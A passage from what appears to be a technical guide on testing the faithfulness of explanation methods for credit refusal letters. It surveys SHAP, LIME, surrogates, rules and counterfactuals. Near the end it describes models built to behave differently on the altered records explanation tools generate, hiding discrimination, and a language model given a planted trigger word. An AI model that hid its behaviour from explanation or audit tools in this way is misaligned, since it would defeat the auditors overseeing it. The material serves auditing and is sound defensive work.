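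The choice between Shapley and one-at-a-time values doesn't change the order of the reasons in the invented model, but it can in other models. *Navigating Disagreement* examines a procedure that Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo, a US bank, proposed for choosing the reasons in refusal letters. The procedure groups related inputs into factors, calculates a Shapley value for each factor against an approved reference profile, and selects the factors with the largest values.

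The paper gives an example in log-odds, a rescaled form of probability. A short history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to the score when they occur together and nothing otherwise. Past delinquency independently adds 3, and recent credit inquiries independently add 2.5. The Shapley calculation assigns 2 each to short history and heavy credit use, so a letter with two reasons cites delinquency and inquiries. But correcting the credit-use entry alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the letter. If that entry were a mistake, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone does not solve the problem in general, because it assigns zero to both factors when either one is enough to trigger a penalty.

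The same paper shows that the bank's selection rule always maximises a particular weighted version of faithfulness correlation. If a lender used the rule to choose its reasons and that version of the metric to test them, its letters would automatically get the highest score. A test can reveal flaws in a method only if it checks for something the method does not already guarantee.

### Choosing the reference value

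Each metric here except infidelity replaces an input with a reference value, and testers often use infidelity that way too. DeYoung and colleagues designed their metrics for text, where a tester can delete words. A credit model usually needs a value for every input, so the firm must choose a value to represent a missing debt or income. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists zero, the population average and samples from the training data among the common choices.

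A reference value of 0 is convenient, but its meaning depends on how the firm coded the data. In the invented model, a 0 for missed payments means that there were none. If the lender had instead recorded "always paid on time" as 1 and any missed payment as 0, the model could make the same decisions, but a reference value of 0 would describe someone who had missed payments. The refused applicant would match the reference on that input, so her missed payments would get an attribution of 0. The problem is worse for income, because a reference value of 0 describes a person with no income.

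An average applicant avoids this but may not match any possible person, whereas a typical approved applicant does. To see how much the choice matters, suppose that 60% of applicants have high debt, 10% have missed payments and 40% have short histories, and that the most common kind of approved applicant has high debt, no missed payments and a long history.

| Reference (illustration) | Shapley values: debt, missed payments, history | List "debt, missed payments": comprehensiveness, sufficiency | List "missed payments": comprehensiveness, sufficiency |
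|---|---|---|---|
| Zero on every input | 0.40, 0.30, 0.05 | 0.70, 0.05 | 0.50, 0.65 |
| Average applicant | 0.17, 0.38, 0.03 | 0.55, 0.03 | 0.45, 0.27 |
| Typical approved applicant | 0, 0.50, 0.05 | 0.50, 0.05 | 0.50, 0.05 |

As with the comparison groups for US refusal letters, the main reason depends on the reference, and so do the test results. When the reference is the typical approved applicant, who also has high debt, the list that omits debt scores the same as the list that includes it. A lender that used this reference both to choose its reasons and to test them would drop debt from the letter, and the test would not detect the omission.

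*Navigating Disagreement* nevertheless argues for using an approved applicant near the cut-off as the reference person. A refusal letter explains why the lender refused rather than approved, the choice matches one of the CFPB's two example methods, and applicants learn most from seeing where they fell short of the standard. These are good grounds for choosing the reasons this way but weaker grounds for testing them this way, because a test should be able to find an omission that the selection method could have caused. The lender could repeat the test with a reference person who has none of the problems, which would reveal the missing debt in the invented model.

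A single reference person is also only one way to represent a removed input. Sarpong and Commey distinguish it from a marginal average, which fills the gap with values from the whole population, and a conditional average, which uses only people who share the applicant's other characteristics. With the single reference of 0, removing the refused applicant's missed payments lowers her risk by 0.50. With values from all applicants, 10% of whom have missed payments, the fall is 0.45. If 30% of applicants with high debt and short histories have missed payments, the conditional fall is 0.35. The two averages agree only when the inputs are independent of one another, which is rare in credit data. Averaging over real applicants can still create combinations of inputs that no real person has, which is a weakness of perturbation tests in general.

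Lenders differ in whom they compare refused applicants with. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) describes one approach that compares each refused applicant with a single approved applicant, who may be the same for everyone or chosen for each case. Another approach uses a group of approved borrowers. A written requirement should specify the applicant or group used for comparison, because a fidelity score can't be reproduced without that information.

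### The FinRegLab and Stanford study

Blattner and colleagues also ran a large test of explanation tools on real credit data. FinRegLab (2022), a US non-profit research centre, first released the work with Stanford researchers in April 2022. The figures here come from the July 2023 update. The tools and models are several years old, but the design is still useful to a lender planning its own test.

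The researchers built four models to predict whether credit card applicants would default within two years, using records from one of the three main US credit bureaus. A logistic regression and a small neural network used 44 inputs, and a larger neural network and a model built from many decision trees used 652. The researchers then drew 3,000 applicants with a default risk above 10% according to the tree model, and treated them as refused. Five technology companies used their own tools to name the four main drivers of each refusal. The researchers added four open-source versions, making nine sets of answers.

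Four of the nine picked the inputs with the largest positive SHAP values, which raised the predicted risk most. Two ranked inputs by the size of their SHAP values and ignored the sign, so they could name an input that had helped the applicant. Three used LIME.

Nobody knew the true reasons, so the researchers compared the four inputs each tool named with four chosen at random. In the nearest-neighbour test, one of two they ran, they looked for another real applicant who closely matched the refused one on the four named inputs, and checked whether the model would approve that person. If it would, something outside the list must have mattered. This test resembles sufficiency, but it needs no reference value or artificial applicants.

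The perturbation test changes the four named inputs and records the change in predicted risk. It shifts numerical inputs by one standard deviation in the applicant's favour, within the range found in the data. In the main version, it always flips yes-or-no inputs and changes categories at random, even if that makes things worse for the applicant. The researchers report similar results from a version that allows only favourable changes.

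| Average result | Positive SHAP values | LIME | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours approved, complex models | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Neighbours approved, logistic regression | 9% | 18% | 27% |
| Change in predicted risk, complex models | −0.04 | +0.01 | 0.00 |
| Change in predicted risk, logistic regression | −0.07 | −0.12 | +0.01 |
| Refused applicants who would pass, complex models | 13% | 3% | 2% |
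| Refused applicants who would pass, logistic regression | 9% | 16% | 2% |

On the complex models, the tools that used positive SHAP values beat random inputs in every comparison, while LIME was barely better than chance. Ignoring the sign of the SHAP values also hurt performance, as one of the tools that did so had 24% of neighbours approved. Blattner and colleagues found that the choice between these approaches mattered much more than how each company implemented them, and the open-source versions did about as well as the commercial ones.

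For the logistic regression, SHAP did better on the test using neighbours, and LIME did better on the test using perturbation. The researchers suggest that LIME's results improved on this simple model because LIME relies on a linear approximation. If a lender had run only one of the tests on such a model, its choice of tool would have depended on which test it ran.

The random benchmark also makes the headline figures less impressive. The complex models would refuse 72% of the neighbours found using LIME, but they would also refuse 67% of the neighbours matched on random inputs. A pass mark of 70% would have let LIME through even though it gave the applicant almost no information.

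The researchers also used a harder benchmark, replacing each named input with the input most closely correlated with it. In the perturbation test, the positive-SHAP tools beat these substitutes on all the complex models, while LIME beat them in 56% of comparisons. This matters for US refusal letters, which must give the real factor and not just a closely correlated one. The nearest-neighbour test can't distinguish between the two, because people who match on an input usually match on its close correlates too.

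For the complex models, changing the four inputs named by even the best tools would have got at most 15% of the refused applicants approved. Some applicants were far above the cut-off, and moving an input by one standard deviation may not bring it to the value of a typical approved applicant. The models also use hundreds of overlapping inputs, so changing four without changing the inputs correlated with them leaves most of the evidence against the applicant in place. The low figure is therefore weak evidence that the lists were wrong. It is better evidence that four separate inputs can't fully explain such a model, and the researchers see promise in explaining groups of related inputs instead.

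Tools that did well on these tests still gave different lists. On the complex models, pairs of positive-SHAP tools shared an average of 1.8 of their four inputs for the same applicant. Grouping the inputs into broader categories, such as loan balance or severe delinquency, raised the overlap to 2.3. Two lenders with the same model and equally good tools could therefore send the same applicant letters that list different reasons.

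The study has limits that affect how far a lender can rely on it. Without known true reasons, its tests can rank tools but can't measure what share of explanations was wrong. The credit bureau required the researchers to mask the names of some inputs, and nobody turned the inputs into the phrases an applicant would read, so the study didn't test for errors at that step. The tree model refused all 3,000 applicants, but the other models may have approved some of them. The researchers also used SHAP values to decide which direction was favourable for the random and correlated inputs, so part of the benchmark depends on one of the methods being tested.

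### Later work on credit and other tabular data

Some later studies of credit explanations measure something other than fidelity. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues, 2024) examines whether taking principal reasons from the top of an attribution shows applicants how to get approved. An explanation can be faithful without showing them this, for instance if the true reason is a past default that the applicant can't undo.

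*Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) tests three commercial language models, including the now dated GPT-4-turbo, on data from LendingClub, a US lender. In the first test, the language model receives a ranking of inputs from an established explanation method, and the researchers check whether its text keeps the order. In the second, the language model produces its own ranking, which the researchers compare with the established method's. Both tests measure agreement with the established method, so if that method's ranking is wrong about the credit model, a language model that reproduces it perfectly will be wrong too. A lender could use the first test to find errors introduced when the language model writes the explanation, but it would still need a perturbation test of the ranking.

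Pereira and colleagues did measure fidelity, though across tabular data in general. They applied LIME, a version of SHAP and feature ablation to several types of model on 32 datasets. To test whether explanations are better for cases the models get right, they compared cases that every model predicted correctly with cases that every model got wrong. Explanation quality did not consistently follow predictive performance. The dataset's complexity and input distribution seemed to matter more. A vendor's fidelity score from another lender's data is therefore weak evidence of how well the same tool will work on a firm's own applicants.

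## Testing surrogate models, rules and counterfactuals

Perturbation tests suit explanations that list, rank or weigh inputs, but other explanations need different tests. A surrogate model should behave like the original model. If an explanation gives a rule, the model should make the same decision for nearly everyone who fits it. If it gives a counterfactual, the change described should be one that would have reversed the decision. A firm can check each of these by running the model, but an explanation that passes one test may fail another.

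### How often a surrogate agrees with the model

The simplest measure of a surrogate is its agreement rate, the share of cases in which it reaches the same decision as the model. The rate doesn't depend on whether the decisions are correct, so a surrogate that matches every decision, including the model's mistakes, gets a perfect score.

Suppose a lender tests a surrogate on 10,000 applicants and it agrees with the model on 96% of them. The two disagree on the other 400, including 300 of the 1,000 applicants the model refused.

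| Model's decision (illustration) | Applicants | Surrogate agrees | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 1,000 | 700 | 70% |
| Approve | 9,000 | 8,900 | 98.9% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,600 | 96% |

Only refused applicants receive refusal letters, so the relevant figure is 70%. The other 300 refused applicants would receive explanations based on a surrogate that would have approved them. The overall rate is also easy to inflate, because a useless surrogate that approves everyone would score 90%. The lender should measure agreement among the people who will receive the explanations. It can also compare the surrogate's decision with the actual decision before sending each letter, and hold the letter back if they differ.

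Agreement on decisions doesn't show that the surrogate uses the same inputs as the model. Suppose all the applicants with both high debt and missed payments have moved house recently, and nobody else has. The rule "refuse if the applicant moved recently" would then match every decision of the invented credit model, which has no input for moving house. A tester could expose the rule by altering only the moving date in these records, which would change the surrogate's decisions but not the model's.

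### Local fit depends on the neighbourhood

A local surrogate such as LIME's only has to imitate the model near one applicant. The usual measure is a locally weighted R², which compares the surrogate's errors with the variation in the model's own scores:

R² = 1 − Σ w(f − g)² / Σ w(f − m)²

Here f is the model's score for an altered copy of the applicant, g is the surrogate's score for that copy, m is the weighted average of the model's scores, and the weight w is larger for copies closer to the applicant. A value of 1 means a perfect fit, and 0 means the surrogate does no better than giving every copy the score m. *s-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) gives LIME's weights as w = exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the distance from the applicant and σ is the width of the neighbourhood.

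The table shows a linear surrogate fitted to the invented model around the refused applicant, using all eight combinations of her three inputs. Each combination's squared distance from hers is the number of inputs that differ.

| Width σ (illustration) | Debt | Missed payments | Short history | Local R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.995 |
| 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
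| 1.3 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Unlimited (equal weights) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.86 |

In this model, a narrow neighbourhood gives almost the same numbers as removing each input alone, and an unlimited one gives the Shapley values. The narrowest surrogate has the best R² because it gives almost no weight to the copies that differ in two or three inputs. It predicts that removing debt and missed payments together would cut the risk by 1.08, but the real fall is 0.70. A required R² is therefore of little use unless the firm also fixes the width of the neighbourhood.

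LIME's default width is hard to defend. It is 0.75 times the square root of the number of inputs (*Beyond Linear Surrogates*, 2025), and Gaudel and colleagues point out that the software includes no justification for the 0.75. *Regional Explanations* (2026) tests LIME on a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, trained on 80% of a set of 1,000 German credit records. On the remaining 20%, a slight change in width could greatly change the weights in the explanation.

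LIME can fail altogether when the neighbourhood is very narrow. When Gaudel and colleagues set the width to 0.1 for a model of wine data, LIME gave every input a coefficient of zero, because almost all the weight fell on the original case and left nothing to fit. Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, identify another cause. LIME's fitting procedure penalises large coefficients, and in a narrow neighbourhood this penalty outweighs the fitting errors. They argue that LIME doesn't need the penalty, since its data come straight from the model and contain no noise.

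Visani and colleagues also turn local R² into a minimum requirement. The user chooses the R² she needs, and the software finds the widest neighbourhood that achieves it. With their example of 0.9, the width for the refused applicant is about 1.3. This stops a firm from narrowing the neighbourhood further to get a better score, but Visani and colleagues offer no argument for 0.9 beyond calling it reasonable.

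Many LIME explanations would not meet that threshold at the software's usual settings. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) explained a random forest's income predictions for 120 people and found a median R² of 0.545, with 20% of explanations below 0.5. When LIME grouped numerical inputs into bands, as it does by default, the median rose to 0.62. The fit improved because the explanation then described the effect of being in an age band, which is easier to approximate than the effect of age.

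A more flexible surrogate can fit the model better. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* replaces LIME's straight line with curves and reports lower errors on every dataset and model it tests. However, a curve is harder to explain in a letter than a single number for each input.

A firm can also test the surrogate on a neighbourhood it chooses, rather than the one LIME used to fit it. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) measures fidelity within a fixed distance of the case. On a small artificial dataset, LIME was less faithful close to the case than further away, because the model's overall shape influenced the fit.

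### Fidelity gaps between groups

A surrogate can also match the model well on average but badly for one demographic group. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, tested for this on four datasets. They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on each, then explained both models with LIME, SHAP and two global surrogates (a decision tree and a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input). They repeated each experiment five times and measured how often each explanation's prediction agreed with the model's for people in the test data.

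The table shows how many percentage points LIME's agreement rate for the worst-served group fell below the average for everyone.

| Data | Groups | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | Sex | 0.8 | 6.9 |
| Law students | Race | 2.0 | 21.4 |
| Intensive-care patients | Sex | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Criminal defendants | Race | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Average fidelity was above 85% in every case, so the surrogate whose fidelity was 21.4 points lower for one racial group would still have passed a test requiring 85% on average. The gaps were mostly small for logistic regression, probably because a linear surrogate suits a linear model. The global surrogates also had gaps, of up to 13.5 points.

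A group's shortfall from the average can understate the difference between groups. For the neural network on census data, the shortfall was 6.9 points, but the gap between the sexes was 20.6 points. These figures imply that the worse-served sex made up about two-thirds of the test data, which pulled the average down towards its own rate. A firm has to decide which statistic to limit when it words its requirement.

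SHAP had no gaps when it used all the inputs, but this was guaranteed because its values always add up to the model's score. They therefore reproduce every prediction, even if individual values are misleading. Gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues limited SHAP to fewer inputs, much as a refusal letter would list only some.

They also tried to close the gaps. Giving extra weight to cases that LIME had got wrong helped with the neural networks on three of the four datasets. Training the law-school network to treat racial groups more equally cut the decision tree's average gap between groups from 7.4 points to 0.8. But the new network predicted that over 99% of students would pass the bar exam, and almost any surrogate can imitate a model that nearly always gives the same answer.

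*Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) also reports gaps with LIME on the census data. Agreement rates for men and women differed by 4.6 to 7.8 points, even with equal numbers of each in the training data. The gap is in the same direction as in the earlier study, but its size depends on the set-up.

Mhasawade and colleagues then used simulated data to look for causes. Under-representing the disadvantaged group in the training data produced gaps of at most 1.6 points for neural networks. When an input's relationship with the outcome differed between groups, the gap reached 27.6 points. Collecting more data on a poorly served group may therefore do little to narrow the gap if the model has learned different patterns for different groups.

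Later studies found disparities between groups in other kinds of explanation. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, tested six feature-attribution methods on five language models that classify text. All six could be significantly less faithful for one gender, even when the models were trained only on data designed to be free of gender bias. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* found similar disparities when language models put SHAP values into words. The language models sometimes replaced a surprising SHAP result with a more intuitive but false one. They did this regardless of the person's group, but some groups more often had the input values that prompted the error. Hiding sex or race from the language model did not remove these disparities, so a lender still has to compare error rates by group.

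### Rules with a built-in minimum

We can test a rule such as "refuse if debt is high and payments were missed" with two measures. Coverage is the share of applicants who meet the rule's conditions. Precision is the share of those applicants who get the decision the rule predicts. Suppose, as before, that 60% of applicants have high debt, 10% have missed payments and 40% have short histories, and that these problems occur independently.

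| Rule for refusal (illustration) | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| High debt | 60% | 10% |
| Missed payments | 10% | 60% |
| High debt and missed payments | 6% | 100% |
| All three problems | 2.4% | 100% |

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, built a minimum precision into the method that writes the rules. Their requirement is

P(precision ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

where τ is the minimum and δ is the accepted chance of missing it. They use 95% for τ and 5% for δ. The method starts with an empty rule, which fits everyone, and adds conditions from the person's record. For each candidate rule, it generates altered cases that fit the rule and runs the model on them. It continues until it is confident enough that the precision is above or below the minimum. Among the rules that pass, it prefers the one with the widest coverage, which in the table is high debt and missed payments.

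This comes close to a testable accuracy requirement, but a rule with 95% precision can still be wrong for one in 20 of the people who fit it. And with δ set at 5%, if a lender generated 50,000 rules, up to 2,500 could be expected to miss the minimum precision.

The guarantee also depends on the population the method draws its cases from. If 96% of applicants with missed payments also had high debt, "missed payments" alone would have 96% precision. The method would select that rule because it covers more cases, and would leave out debt, even though the refused applicant would have been approved with low debt.

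Ribeiro and colleagues tested the rules on new people, with three models on each of three datasets. On LendingClub loans, average precision was between 96.7% and 99.7%, and coverage was between 16.6% and 28.6%. On data about former prisoners, average precision fell just below the 95% minimum for two of the three models, at 94.8% and 93.4%.

Rules work worst for people near the cut-off. In one example, the model gave a man a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000, and the rule needed nine of his 12 characteristics to reach the required precision. A rule that repeats a person's entire record always meets the required precision, so a firm must also limit the rule's length or set a minimum coverage. The Alan Turing Institute, a UK research institute, warns that the method may find no suitable rule if the required precision is too high.

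A formal sufficient reason allows no exceptions. It is a set of the applicant's input values that guarantees the decision whatever values the other inputs take within a defined domain. In the invented model, high debt and missed payments are a sufficient reason for refusal, because the risk is 0.80 with a long history and 0.85 with a short one. It doesn't matter how common each combination is in the population, so "missed payments" alone would not be sufficient even if only one applicant in a million had missed payments and low debt.

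Checking by brute force a reason that fixes four of 44 yes-or-no inputs would take about a trillion runs of the model. A program can check a single decision tree quickly by looking for a branch that fits the reason but ends in approval. But for neural networks and large groups of trees, no known method is fast in every case. If the domain includes applicants with implausibly high incomes, the reason may also have to mention income just to exclude them.

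### Counterfactuals can be valid but uninformative

A counterfactual is valid if the stated change reverses the model's decision. For the refused applicant, "you would have been approved without the missed payments" is valid, because her risk would fall to 0.35 and the model would approve her. "You would have been approved with a longer credit history" is invalid, because her risk would still be 0.80.

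The validity rate is the share of counterfactuals that pass this check. The firm can run the check on every letter, so it has little reason to accept a rate below 100%. It should test the wording the applicant receives, since "reduce your debt" may be invalid if she needs to reduce it by at least $5,000.

But a valid counterfactual may include unnecessary changes. "You would have been approved without the missed payments and with a longer history" is valid, at a risk of 0.30, but the applicant would have been approved without the longer history. The firm can detect this by undoing each change in turn. If the refusal doesn't return, that change was unnecessary.

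Even a counterfactual with no unnecessary changes can omit the main reasons for a decision. Suppose the lender's model also subtracts 0.40 from the risk of anyone with a guarantor. The refused applicant would have been approved if she had a guarantor, because her risk would have been 0.45. That counterfactual is valid and may be useful to her, but it doesn't mention the debt or the missed payments that raised her risk. Similarly, the counterfactual about missed payments leaves out her high debt. A US lender that sent only the missed-payments counterfactual could pass a validity test on every letter and still omit a principal reason for refusal.

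## Whether the fidelity metrics can be trusted

A pass mark protects applicants only if the explanations that pass are more accurate than the ones that fail. A lender can't check this directly, because nobody knows the true reasons behind a complex model's decisions. Any metric therefore has to be judged by indirect evidence, and researchers have found several problems with that evidence.

### Altered records unlike the training data

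Perturbation tests can make the model score people who couldn't exist. If a tester sets an applicant's number of loans to 0 but leaves her loan balance at $12,000, the new record is contradictory. The model still returns a score, but its training data contained no such records. A large fall in the predicted risk could mean that the number of loans mattered, or only that the model behaves erratically on impossible records.

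In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The tester removes the inputs an explanation method ranks highest, trains a new model on the remaining data and measures how much accuracy falls. Because the new model was trained without those inputs, a fall should reflect lost information. Hooker and colleagues repeated the training five times for each method and each level of removal. In their test on artificial data, accuracy held steady until 75% of the inputs had been removed, the point at which the removals reached the informative inputs.

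ROAR tests a retrained model rather than the one that refused the applicant. Suppose nearly everyone with high debt also has missed payments. A model retrained without debt could use missed payments instead and lose almost no accuracy. Debt would then look unimportant under ROAR, even if the original model relied on it. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that when inputs are completely redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. This is a serious weakness for US refusal letters, in which the lender must name the factor it actually scored. ROAR also rates a method across a whole dataset, so a lender can't use it to check whether a particular letter is right.

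Retraining doesn't remove every bias either. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR and a related metric, ROAD, persistently favour blurry explanations of images. That bias has no obvious equivalent in credit data.

Another remedy is to train the original model on altered records from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution faithful if it predicts the effects of a specified family of changes within a stated tolerance, and if the model's training covered the records those changes produce. A lender could meet the second condition by blanking out inputs at random during training, but only if it builds its own model rather than buying a finished one. Even then, it would be changing its credit model to suit the test.

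A lender that doesn't retrain its model can still restrict its tests to plausible records, as the nearest-neighbour test in the FinRegLab and Stanford study does. But that test, like ROAR, works poorly when inputs are correlated.

### Explanations that ignore the model

Adebayo and colleagues (2018) proposed a simpler check for neural networks. The tester replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers and runs the explanation method again. The explanations should change, because the network has lost what it learned. With some methods they barely did, so those explanations can't have depended much on what the network had learned.

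Randomisation tests matter less for tools that query a credit model from outside. SHAP, for example, calculates its values from the model's scores, so the values change when the scores do. Pereira and colleagues left randomisation tests out of their comparison of metrics on tabular data because they consider such tests more useful for deep learning.

A lender could still apply the idea to the whole process that produces its letters by training a copy of the credit model on shuffled repayment outcomes and generating letters from that copy. If the same reasons kept appearing, they would be coming from something other than the credit model, such as the table of standard phrases or a language model's tendency to produce intuitive reasons. Passing this check proves little, because a tool that picked reasons at random would also give different reasons.

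### Metrics that disagree

Tomsett and colleagues (2020) tested metrics for image explanations with methods that psychologists use to check whether a questionnaire is reliable. They found that the metrics do not measure the same notion of fidelity, according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*.

Explanation methods disagree with each other too. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A firm needs a metric to choose between such methods, so it has a problem if different metrics favor different methods.

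Pereira and colleagues show how this happens on tabular data. They scored three explanation methods with two fidelity metrics. The first, Faithfulness Estimate, measures whether altering inputs changes the model's prediction in line with the attributions. The second, selectivity, is the deletion metric described earlier. The table gives the range of average scores across ten bands of model performance, for cases that every model predicted correctly.

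| Method | Faithfulness Estimate (higher is better) | Selectivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.81 to 0.94 | 0.28 to 0.64 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.28 to 0.57 | 0.29 to 0.63 |
| LIME | −0.08 to 0.28 | 0.30 to 0.63 |

Feature ablation scores much better than the other two methods on Faithfulness Estimate, but on selectivity the three never differ by more than about 0.04 within a band. Pereira and colleagues suggest that feature ablation does so well on Faithfulness Estimate because both alter inputs and record the change in the prediction. The one-at-a-time values in the invented credit model got their perfect infidelity score for the same reason. A firm that tested feature ablation with Faithfulness Estimate would therefore learn very little.

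LIME and Kernel SHAP may have scored low partly because of their settings. Pereira and colleagues ran LIME with a neighbourhood width of 0.1, and they note that LIME is sensitive to this choice. Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values from a sample of input combinations, and they gave it only 200 samples per case, although one dataset had 1,776 inputs.

### Questions an attribution can't answer

An attribution can pass a fidelity test and still not answer the question someone asks of it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that some attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at revealing how a model behaves. Their result applies under three conditions:

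- The method is complete, so its attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score in a reference population.
- The method is linear. If a model simply adds up a separate function of each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function.
- The model comes from a moderately rich class, flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and another way elsewhere.

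SHAP and Integrated Gradients (a method for neural networks) are both complete and linear. Neural networks easily meet the third condition. The theorem shows that these methods can fail, but it doesn't show that they usually do.

Two hypothetical models show how the failure arises. Each has one input, the share of her credit limit that an applicant uses, and refuses credit at a risk of 0.50 or more.

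| Share of limit used (illustration) | Risk in model A | Risk in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 60% (the applicant) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 70% | 0.80 | 0.40 |

If the reference population divides evenly among the four levels, the average risk is 0.525 in both models. A complete method must therefore give the applicant's credit use an attribution of 0.075 in both. However, reducing her use to 50% would get her approved by model A but raise her risk to 0.80 in model B. A perturbation test that removed her credit use by averaging over the population wouldn't reveal this difference, because her risk would fall by 0.075 in both models.

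A lender could prevent this reversal by requiring that the model's predicted risk never falls as credit use rises. But two models that meet this requirement can still give the same attribution when, near the applicant's current credit use, predicted risk rises steeply in one and stays flat in the other. The attribution therefore wouldn't show whether using slightly less credit would help her.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first, then running the model repeatedly to answer it. In the example, one run at 50% is enough. If staff tell applicants what a change would do, the lender should test that statement directly, because a good attribution score doesn't support it.

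*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes the theorem as unsurprising because nobody would expect a linear explanation to capture a highly non-linear model. It claims a more damaging result, that attribution can fail even for very simple functions with just one group of correlated inputs. It proposes giving attributions to groups of inputs, an approach the FinRegLab and Stanford researchers also liked.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) also suggests that an attribution can support a claim about the size of an effect but not its direction. The study compares SHAP values for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of manipulating those features. SHAP tracked the size of the effects moderately well, with correlations of 0.26 and 0.28 in two set-ups, but did not reliably track their direction. The features were not credit inputs, so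 the study does not show how often SHAP gets the direction wrong in lending. But it supports testing size and direction separately, because a refusal letter is wrong if it gives a factor that counted in the applicant's favour as a reason for refusal.

### Tests with planted answers

Researchers can mark explanations right or wrong if they decide in advance what the model relies on. OpenXAI, a set of benchmarks for explanation methods, includes artificial data drawn in clusters. If a model is as accurate as possible on this data, the correct attributions for each cluster follow mathematically. However, *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) points out that a trained model may be less accurate than that and rely on something else. A faithful explanation of that model would then score badly.

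Lee and colleagues avoid this by setting the weights of small neural networks by hand, so they know exactly how each network works. Each network isolates one kind of behaviour, such as one input cancelling another. The table shows the average squared error of four methods on four of these networks, where 0 is perfect.

| Method | Weighted sum | Cancelling inputs | Interacting inputs | All conditions required |
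|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.010 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.355 |
| LIME (linear) | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.064 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Every method succeeds on the weighted sum, so a vendor that demonstrates its tool on a linear model has shown very little. The first two methods estimate Shapley values, yet Kernel SHAP's error is over 30 times the other's when all conditions are required. Most of that difference probably comes from the estimation. A lender that uses Kernel SHAP should therefore check its estimates against exact Shapley values on a model small enough for the exact values to be calculated.

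The benchmark also exposed a fault in Captum, a widely used software library. Its version of DeepLIFT, another method for neural networks, gave large attributions to inputs that had no effect on the prediction, when it should have ignored them. The average error was 62.9, and it fell to 0 when Lee and colleagues applied the method as its inventors had described.

Even a planted answer depends on how importance is defined. Lee and colleagues define the correct attributions by setting inputs to a reference value, usually 0, and recording the effect. If this were done one input at a time in the invented credit model, the one-at-a-time values would be correct by definition. The Shapley values would be wrong by 0.20 for both debt and missed payments, although they only divide the interaction differently. Some of the errors in the table may therefore reflect a different definition of importance.

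Lee and colleagues also planted shortcuts in trained models. In one set of images, certain shapes appeared more often against certain backgrounds, which encouraged the model to rely on the background. For one type of network, the shape received about 95% of the attribution with balanced backgrounds and about 50% with the shortcut, so the explanations had correctly shifted towards the background. For a second type, the shape received only about 70% even with balanced backgrounds. Because these networks had learned from data, nobody could be sure whether the explanations were wrong or the network really used the background.

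Lee and colleagues trained a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared, and tested whether explanation methods could locate that word. The scores depended heavily on how reliably the model responded to the trigger. When it responded reliably, feature ablation got a perfect score of 1.00 and Shapley value sampling got 0.67. With a version that responded less reliably, no method scored above 0.08.

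Lee and colleagues acknowledge that success on handcrafted networks may not carry over to real ones. Most of their tabular networks have ten inputs, whereas a credit model can have hundreds that overlap. A lender can run a more realistic test by planting a rule in a copy of its production model, such as making a particular input decisive for some applicants, and counting how many of the resulting letters cite that input. It can also test the metric by feeding it letters known to be wrong and counting how many fail. The results cover only the kinds of error the lender thought to plant.

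### Models built to mislead their explanations

Slack and colleagues (2020) showed that someone can build a model whose explanations hide what it does. LIME and SHAP explain a model by testing it on altered records, which often look different from real ones. A model can therefore discriminate against real applicants but show no bias on the records an explanation tool creates. According to Sarpong and Commey, other researchers have produced arbitrary explanations with almost no change in a model's predictions.

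If the fidelity test alters records in the same way as the explanation tool, a model that treats altered records differently from real ones can still pass. The explanation would match the model's behaviour on artificial records but not the decisions that affected people. An auditor who suspects a lender should compare decisions on real applicants, and should not tell the lender how she chooses any altered records. She also needs to confirm that the model under test is the one in use.

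A lender can also mislead an auditor more simply, by trying several reference values and metrics and reporting the combination with the best result. It doesn't have to tamper with the model, and every number in the report can be correct.

### The three choices behind a metric

In *Navigating Disagreement*, Grant Shanklin, Jiří Němeček and Asia Biega offer a way to decide which metric suits a particular use. They rewrite eight common metrics in terms of the three decisions described earlier, which they call the comparisons, the assessment and the aggregation.

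Suppose a letter says that the applicant would have got credit without her missed payments. We can test this by removing the missed payments from her record and checking whether her predicted risk falls below the cut-off. A natural measure across many letters is the share whose statements are true. A metric that averaged changes in risk over random sets of inputs would not test whether these statements are true.

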